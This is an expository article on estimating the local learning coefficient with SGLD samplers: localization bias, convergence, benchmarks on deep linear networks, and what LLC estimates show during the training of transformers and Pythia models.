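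The gamma distribution also has variance λ/(nβ)², so (nβ)² times the variance of the sampled losses is another estimate of λ. This estimate, which Takio and Suzuki attribute to Imai, doesn't need L(w*), but it is sensitive to noise in the measured losses. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, tested it on u² with nβ = 10,000, adding noise of standard deviation 0.002 to each loss measurement and averaging 64 measurements per sample. The estimate was 6.8 instead of about 0.55. Cai then measured the noise variance by evaluating the same parameters repeatedly, and subtracting it brought the estimate down to 0.58. This noise averages out in Lau and colleagues' estimator, but an error in L(w*) does not, and at nβ = 10,000 an error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 10.

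### Keeping the sampler local

A network has many minima, and at degenerate ones a sampler can drift away along flat directions. Lau and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian prior centred on w*, which adds a pull toward w* to the SGLD update:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) [nβ × (average of ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ) over the minibatch) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + √ε zₜ

The user has to choose several settings:

- The step size ε controls how fast the chain explores and how large its numerical error is. If ε is too small, the chain doesn't spread out in time and the estimate is too low. If ε is too large, the estimate is too high or the chain diverges.
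- The product nβ determines how far above L(w*) the chain typically goes, which is λ/(nβ).
- The localization strength γ limits the distance from w*. In a direction where the loss is constant, the standard deviation is 1/√γ.
- The burn-in is the number of early draws to discard. The chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, so keeping these draws lowers the estimate.
- A larger number of draws reduces the random error of the average, though less than the count suggests, because successive draws are similar.
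- Running several chains reduces the random error further, and disagreement between them reveals that some have diverged or not yet settled. It does not remove a bias that all the chains share.

For u² at nβ = 10,000, Cai's formula gives an estimate of 0.526 at ε = 0.00001 and 0.556 at ε = 0.00002. To choose ε for a network, Lau and colleagues calculate how often the classical accept-or-reject rule would accept the chain's steps, and aim for 90 to 95 percent. Their printed advice to increase the step size when acceptance falls below this range is backwards, because low acceptance indicates large numerical errors.

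The pull toward w* biases the estimate. In a direction of curvature μ, the loss is μu²/2 and the pull adds γu²/2 to U, so the samples have variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The direction's contribution to the estimate is then

½ × x/(1 + x), where x = nβμ/γ

The correct value is 1/2, but the formula gives 0.495 at x = 100, 0.25 at x = 1 and 0.045 at x = 0.1. In effect, the estimator counts the directions whose curvature is well above γ/(nβ) and mostly ignores the rest. Lau and colleagues recommend γ between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the chains. With γ = 1 and a million data points, the threshold γ/(nβ) is 0.000014.

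*Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses much stronger localization, sampling around the language model Gemma 2 9B with nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000. These settings put the threshold at a curvature of 167, and a direction of curvature 1 would contribute 0.003 to an LLC estimate. The paper aims to correct biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers, so its settings need not suit LLC estimation. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the LLC estimate for a single trained network changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of γ. The formula predicts this if the curvatures are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Estimates are therefore comparable only if they use the same settings.

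Localization also affects degenerate directions. For u²v² with nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25, Cai calculates an estimate of 0.43. The error shrinks only logarithmically as nβ grows. By Cai's approximation, reaching 0.49 at the same γ would require nβ above 10⁴¹.

A short chain keeps samples near the starting point, much as a strong pull does. For networks of about 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps. In a flat direction, the added noise produces a variance of only 50,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.001, whereas the localized posterior has variance 1. The short run therefore confined the chain about as tightly as γ = 1,000 would have, and the value of γ hardly mattered. The loss can still look settled, because movement in directions of low curvature raises it very slowly. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slight upward slope in the loss can indicate that the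 learning coefficient is seriously underestimated.

The LLC is defined only when w* is a local minimum, but *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* applies the estimator throughout training.

The 2024 paper defends this by citing Lau and colleagues' finding that, at trained parameters, the estimator recovers the learning coefficient of a nearby minimum. Early in training there may be no minimum nearby. If the loss has a constant slope g at w*, the chain drifts downhill until the pull toward w* balances the slope, and Cai shows that the estimate is then −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and a slope of 0.1, this is −100. The variance-based estimate has the same magnitude but is positive, so its sign doesn't reveal the problem.

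Negative estimates can also occur at stationary points that have points with lower loss nearby. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that chains starting at such points dropped to a lower-loss state when the step size was too large. Smaller steps helped but required more draws. A stronger pull toward the starting point would also keep the chain in place, but it would increase localization bias.

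Sampler settings that work for one network may fail on another. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), tuning the sampler on a small network gave an LLC estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2, while settings carried over from a different network gave 157 ± 57. For a single inactive unit, no settings worked and the estimate was negative.

### Sampling without a convergence guarantee

Watanabe's theorem assumes a prior that is zero outside a bounded region, but a Gaussian is positive everywhere. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their localized version still yields the LLC under suitable conditions on γ. No theorem shows that SGLD correctly samples the localized posterior of a deep network.

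*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains why the existing convergence proofs don't apply. These proofs require the gradient of U to grow at most linearly with distance. A deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, violates this condition. With N layers, its squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so the gradient grows faster than linearly when N ≥ 2.

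The simplest example is U = w⁴ with ε = 0.01. Without noise, each step multiplies w by 1 − 0.02w². Beyond |w| = 10 this factor is below −1, so the chain overshoots by more each time. Starting from 11, it goes to −15.6, then 61, then −4,390. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a chain that runs forever will eventually enter this region, and it has no stationary distribution. But a chain that starts near zero mostly stays within |w| = 1, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, so in practice it never reaches |w| = 10.

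The failure of the global proofs is thus compatible with good local sampling, but it doesn't explain why local sampling works. Hitchcock and Hoogland leave that explanation as an open problem. They argue that proving convergence on a bounded region wouldn't be enough, because nothing confines the actual chains to such a region.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses full gradients and the accept-or-reject rule. The estimates agreed for a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, on datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, and SGLD was much faster on the large datasets. This suggests that minibatch noise and finite step size caused little error there. Both chains could still have been too short, since they used the same step size and starting point.

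### A benchmark with known answers

Deep linear networks violate the assumptions of the proofs, but they are among the few networks with known LLCs. A formula by Aoyagi gives the learning coefficient of the whole model. Lau and colleagues compared this value with SGLD estimates in networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement, although some chains diverged. However, they estimated the LLC at randomly chosen minima, where it can be higher than Aoyagi's value.

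For example, suppose a network with two 2 × 2 weight matrices has to output zero for every input. If the first matrix is the identity and the second is zero, the data determine all four entries of the second, and the LLC is 2. If both matrices are zero, the LLC is 3/2, the value Aoyagi's formula gives. An estimate of 3/2 at the first minimum would therefore be wrong even though it matches the formula.

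Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing minima with exactly known LLCs. Their "special" minima have the lowest LLC in the network, so Aoyagi's formula applies. For "generic" minima, which are usually less degenerate, they calculated the LLC by solving a series of integer optimization problems. This calculation is feasible only up to about 10,000 parameters, whereas the tests at special minima went up to about 100 million. Each run used γ = 1, a million data points and 50,000 steps, of which they discarded the first 90 percent.

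They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. RMSProp-SGLD divides each parameter's step size by a running root-mean-square of its gradient and adjusts the noise to match. AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum and friction to the chain, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs.

Separate step sizes help when some directions are much steeper than others, but they introduce an error because they vary as the chain moves and Hitchcock and Hoogland's algorithm does not correct for this. Constant step sizes would leave the target distribution unchanged.

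In networks of about 10 million parameters, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, their estimates varied less, and they ranked networks by LLC more reliably. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 parameters and narrower at 100 million. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found RMSProp-SGLD better than plain SGLD in a separate test on a deep linear network.

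The samplers also fail in different ways. When the step is too large, RMSProp-SGLD produces spikes in the loss and estimates far above d/2, the largest possible value, so the user can tell that something is wrong. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, without an obvious sign. Plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong numbers, as Hitchcock and Hoogland saw in a small language model. Although RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD are similarly accurate, they prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easier to notice.

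The comparison between special and generic minima in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters complicates this recommendation. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic minima but underestimated the LLC at special ones, and larger steps mostly led to more failed runs. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD consistently overestimated the LLC at generic minima, but at most mildly overestimated it at special ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall in these small networks, but nobody knows whether they also perform best at generic minima of larger networks.

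Special minima have lower LLCs than the other kind. Plain SGLD underestimates the low values and RMSProp-SGLD overestimates the high ones, so both exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of minima. If the same biases occur in other networks, a sampler could correctly show that a network has become more degenerate but overestimate the change.

Deep linear networks cover only some forms of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises, as for u² or u²v². They have no degeneracy like that of u⁴, where one such direction contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2. Few exact values are available for checking estimates in nonlinear networks. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* tested SGLD on a network that adds two numbers modulo a prime. The estimates differed from the theoretical values by a roughly constant factor of less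 than two.

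## What the estimates show during training, and whether they measure the right thing

Researchers in developmental interpretability estimate the LLC at many checkpoints of a training run and plot it against training time. They hope that bends in the curve show when new structure forms in the network, even if nobody knows in advance what structure to look for. Much of this work comes from Timaeus, a research organisation whose researchers joined Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 as Sequent.

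### Stages, attention heads and compression

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland and colleagues studied the training of two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They divided the training of the first, a two-layer language model with about three million parameters, into five stages at the turning points of the LLC curve, which fell at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps. They then checked what the model learned in each stage. It first learned which word tends to follow which, and then longer common phrases. In the third and fourth stages it developed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. The LLC rose in most stages but dipped in the third. In the other transformer, which learned to solve regression problems from examples in its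 input, the LLC fell during parts of training while the loss kept improving.

Hoogland and colleagues regard the match between stages and behaviour as suggestive evidence that degeneracy and development are linked. Many abilities change early in training, so some changes would coincide with a stage boundary by chance.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), George Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Their model had two layers and 16 heads. They let the sampler change the weights of one head at a time while all other weights stayed fixed. Heads with similar roles, such as the induction heads, had similar LLC curves over training. They also estimated the LLC using the loss on particular kinds of text, such as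 computer code, to see which data each head specialized in. Most of the heads' roles had already been identified by other methods, so the comparison tested the LLC estimates, though only in a very small model.

Large models have no known LLCs to compare estimates with. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) therefore used how far a model can be compressed as an independent check. They tested Pythia models, which are open language models with public checkpoints, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

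Their argument for a connection starts from volume. Rounding d weights to a grid of spacing h confines the parameters to a cell of volume h^d. If this cell has to fit into the region where the loss rises by at most r, whose volume is roughly r^λ, then h is about r^(λ/d). The number of bits per weight is then

log₂(1/h) ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/r)

A network with a higher LLC should need more bits. Within each model, the critical number of values did rise with the estimated LLC, and a straight line fit this relationship over a large range of checkpoints with an R² of at least 0.98.

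This is weaker support than the fit suggests. Both quantities increase with training time, and plotting the critical number of values against the training step gave similar curves. Urdshals and colleagues also left some checkpoints out of the fits. The formula predicts a far smaller effect than they observed. For r = 0.5 the logarithm is 1, and the estimated LLCs were in the hundreds, so an LLC increase of 100 in a model with a billion parameters should require an extra 0.0000001 bits per weight. The formula could account for the results only if the true LLCs were vastly larger than the estimates and changed along with them.

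Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but the relationship flattened late in training for the largest model. When they added noise of the same size to every weight, they found no simple relationship, probably because the weights change in size during training.

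### Describing a checkpoint and explaining a transition

All these studies use the LLC to describe the loss around a given checkpoint. This doesn't require SGD to behave like Langevin dynamics, because the researcher runs the sampler after training and could apply it to parameters from any source. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption openly, treating the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as its own Bayesian model.

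A more ambitious claim is that training stages are phase transitions of the Bayesian posterior. In singular learning theory, the posterior for n data points concentrates in the region where nL + λ log n is lowest, where L is the region's loss and λ is its learning coefficient. Suppose one region has λ = 10 and another has λ = 20 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The second region's loss term is lower by 0.01n, and its complexity term is higher by 10 log n. These differences are equal at about 9,100 data points. With 5,000 points, the simpler region has about e³⁵ times the posterior mass of the more complex one. With 20,000, the more complex region has about e¹⁰¹ times the mass of the simpler one.

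In this theory, the transition happens as data accumulate. SGD usually trains on a fixed dataset while the number of steps increases. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* compared the two processes in a small network that must compress many features into a few dimensions. In both, the loss fell in jumps as the LLC rose. The resemblance suggests that SGD's transitions may have Bayesian counterparts, but the formula above doesn't include training time. Urdshals and colleagues write that the Bayesian case has a mature theory, whereas the observations for SGD "remain empirical results".

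In grokking, a network memorizes its training data and only much later starts to perform well on new data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studied this in two-layer networks learning addition modulo 53, with 100 random seeds. After the networks had fitted the training data, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on new data rose sharply. Both the memorizing and the generalizing solutions have nearly zero training loss, and the number of training examples n is fixed, so the posterior gives more weight to the solution with the lower LLC from the beginning. The theory does not predict when SGD will find that solution, and the paper leaves the connection to SGD open.

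The trace of the Hessian also peaked before the networks generalized and then fell, so one could have detected this transition from ordinary curvature too. The two measures diverged only afterwards, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The descriptive claim depends on measuring the right quantity at each checkpoint. In the middle of training the loss usually still has a slope, which can make the usual estimate negative. For such checkpoints, Cai uses the variance-based estimate with the evaluation noise subtracted. The method evaluates the loss N times at each sampled point, on fresh minibatches, and computes

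(nβ)² × (variance of the average losses across points − mean of s²/N)

where s² is the variance of the N evaluations at a single point. The subtraction is unbiased for whatever path the chain took, whether or not the chain has converged. For the same reason it cannot correct a chain that samples the wrong distribution.

Cai applied the method to five networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, with five sampling runs per checkpoint. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The averages were:

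| Epoch | Estimate from the mean loss | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

At epoch 40, evaluation noise accounted for 77.5 percent of the uncorrected variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, while the variance corrected for this noise rose. A researcher looking for stages would therefore see a turning point in only one of the curves.

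The estimate based on the mean loss was negative for roughly the first eight epochs, and whether it later rose or fell depended on the reference loss. Between epochs 40 and 100, it rose by 121 when the reference was the checkpoint's own loss, as in Lau and colleagues' estimator, fell by 26 when the reference was the lowest loss along the chain, and fell by 412 with a fixed reference from the final checkpoint.

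The corrected variance isn't an LLC at these checkpoints either, because a slope in the loss inflates it. Part of the high value at epoch 1 is probably due to the loss still being steep. The late rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization strength, but it disappeared after linear residualization, which removes the part of the variation that a linear fit explains. Cai therefore presents the method as a diagnostic tied to a chosen distance from the checkpoint.

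### A test on a billion-parameter model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked how far the sampler moves in a large language model and whether its estimates agree with what the model's components do. They used all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each position separately. The task was to predict the closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The final model does this correctly 59.5 percent of the time. Before measuring any geometry, they used interventions to identify 26 components that carry out the task.

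They then ran plain SGLD with the reference software library's settings: γ = 100, 160 steps, and nβ = 636, with 1,700 as an alternative. They ran two chains in each of 24 conditions, covering five components and the full model at four checkpoints each. A chain counted as local if the model's predictions at its end point had barely changed and no group of weights had moved by more than half its typical size. The last column gives the full model's loss on the closing brackets at the final checkpoint, where the unperturbed model's loss is 1.38.

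| Settings | Median displacement, in typical weight sizes | Chains that stayed local | Loss at the end of the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε = 0.00001, nβ = 636 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| ε = 0.0001, nβ = 636 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| ε = 0.00001, nβ = 1,700 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| ε = 0.0001, nβ = 1,700 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
| ε = 0.0000001, γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

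The displacement comes almost entirely from the added noise. Over 160 steps of size 0.00001, noise moves each weight by about √0.0016 = 0.04, which is several times the size of a typical weight in this model. The pull toward the checkpoint has little effect over so few steps. A longer run would move the weights further, since γ = 100 allows a standard deviation of 0.1 in flat directions.

The estimates were negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions. At the smaller step size, their medians were −172 and −544 for the two values of nβ. The sampler had in effect trained the model on the bracket strings, and the loss fell below its starting value. The negative estimates are partly due to the choice of task. Pythia learned from general text, so there is no reason to expect its checkpoints to be minima of the loss on artificial brackets. The problem may be milder on the original training data. The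 choice of task doesn't explain the displacement, because the added noise is the same whatever the loss.

A much stronger pull keeps the chain local but can make the gradient of the loss negligible. Ji and colleagues calculate that γ has to be about 700,000 to hold the weights within a twentieth of their typical size. At that value, with nβ = 636, directions with curvature below about 1,100 contribute little to the estimate, and the chain samples the Gaussian prior.

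### What the local estimates measured

Ji and colleagues also measured the geometry using methods that keep the parameters near the checkpoint. They replaced the task loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the perturbed model's. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the checkpoint, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. For the final checkpoint, they sampled one component at a time with an accept-or-reject method and scaled the moves to the typical size of the weights.

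The resulting LLC estimates ranked the 144 components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. Ablation means setting a component's output to zero and measuring how much the predictions change. These correlations are the best evidence so far that local geometry reflects the roles of components in a language model of this size.

However, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the components' total curvature. The formula for localization bias explains why. Each direction contributes ½ × x/(1 + x), where x is its curvature times nβ/γ. At these settings, x was far below 1 in nearly all directions, so each of those directions contributed about x/2, and the sum measured total curvature rather than how many directions the data constrain.

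A larger nβ brings the estimate closer to a count of constrained directions. Ji and colleagues computed this count from the curvatures, without sampling, and found that it never levelled off. It grew about fifteenfold as nβ/γ rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, because the curvatures have no gap that separates constrained directions from free ones. Terms of the loss beyond the quadratic changed the estimate by only about 0.03 percent at 10⁴, so the higher-order degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from curvature was barely detectable at distances where the predictions stay the same.

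The count also missed part of what developmental interpretability is meant to detect. Over training, changes in the count had a median correlation with changes in ablation effects of 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by having larger effects along directions that were already constrained. The LLC measures how the volume scales and does not depend on how steep a constrained direction is, so even an exact value would not reflect this growth.

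Total curvature did better, with a median correlation of 0.51 between its changes and changes in ablation effects. But most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. Pairing each component's curvature with the median ablation effect of all components, instead of its own, still gave a correlation of 0.50.

At the final checkpoint, the correlation was much weaker for brackets in natural text, at 0.16, and slightly negative among the heads. That comparison used only 177 bracket positions, against 5,493 in the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for natural text. With a different scaling of the weights and a narrower prior, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The result therefore depends on the units used to measure a change in the weights, which do not affect the exact LLC.

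The study covers one model and one task, and it tested plain SGLD with short chains. Urdshals and colleagues used RMSProp-SGLD on ordinary text, with γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so the displacements in the table don't directly apply to their estimates. But their chains weren't longer than the study's, at 100 steps for models with a billion or more parameters.

### Can trends be right when the values are wrong?

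Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values of their estimates are unrealistic for such large networks, and that the theoretically justified temperature, β = 1/log n, didn't give stable estimates. They compare checkpoints of a single model at fixed settings, hypothesizing that any distortion from the settings doesn't affect the comparison. The grokking paper's estimates varied by orders of magnitude with γ and the sampler's step size, so it also kept both fixed and interpreted only relative differences.

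Rankings can stay stable even when the estimates change. In another SGLD experiment, Ji and colleagues averaged either all steps of each chain or only the later ones. Using only the later steps nearly doubled the typical estimate, yet the two rankings of components had a median correlation of 0.994.

Even with fixed settings, estimates from different points in training may not be comparable. Suppose 1,000 directions all have x = 9.4, so together they contribute 452 to the estimate. If every curvature falls by a factor of 9.4, then x falls to 1 and the contribution falls to 250, although the true LLC is 500 throughout. A change of this size is realistic, since the total curvature of Pythia-1B's components fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training before rising again.

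In a more extreme case, the SGLD experiment just mentioned used a very weak pull and nβ = 1.77. The noise damaged the full model so badly that the loss after perturbation was roughly the same at most checkpoints. Subtracting each checkpoint's own loss from this nearly constant value gives a curve that rises whenever the training loss falls. The trend was clear and reproducible, but it mostly mirrored the loss curve: over the 154 checkpoints, the estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss.

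In the same experiment, the estimates for single components did follow the development of an internal signal for the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and training time. None of the local measurements followed it. But changes in the estimates from one checkpoint to the next had a correlation of only 0.02 with changes in the signal, so the estimates did not show when the signal formed.

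The grokking paper derives an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 for a generalizing network of width K that adds modulo p, and its estimates grew linearly with both K and p, as the formula predicts. But such a network has 3pK parameters, so its LLC would be 3pK/2 if it had no degeneracy, which is only K/2 more than the formula gives. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, compared with 81,408 without degeneracy. Both values grow linearly with K and p, so a linear trend cannot distinguish between them.

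Retraining is a more demanding test because it can show that a prediction is wrong. Hitchcock and colleagues used SGLD samples to estimate susceptibilities, which measure how the average loss around a checkpoint would respond to a small change in the data. Their 15-million-parameter transformer modelled grids in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. Based on the susceptibilities, sparsely filled grids should teach this property best, and models retrained on more of them did learn it faster. In *Patterning in Practice*, reweighting the training data by susceptibilities raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on test items where style points to the wrong answer, and lowered it by 14.0 points where style points to the right one. Successful predictions like these require the sampled losses to vary together in an informative way,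 but that could happen even if the chains never reached the distribution that defines the LLC.
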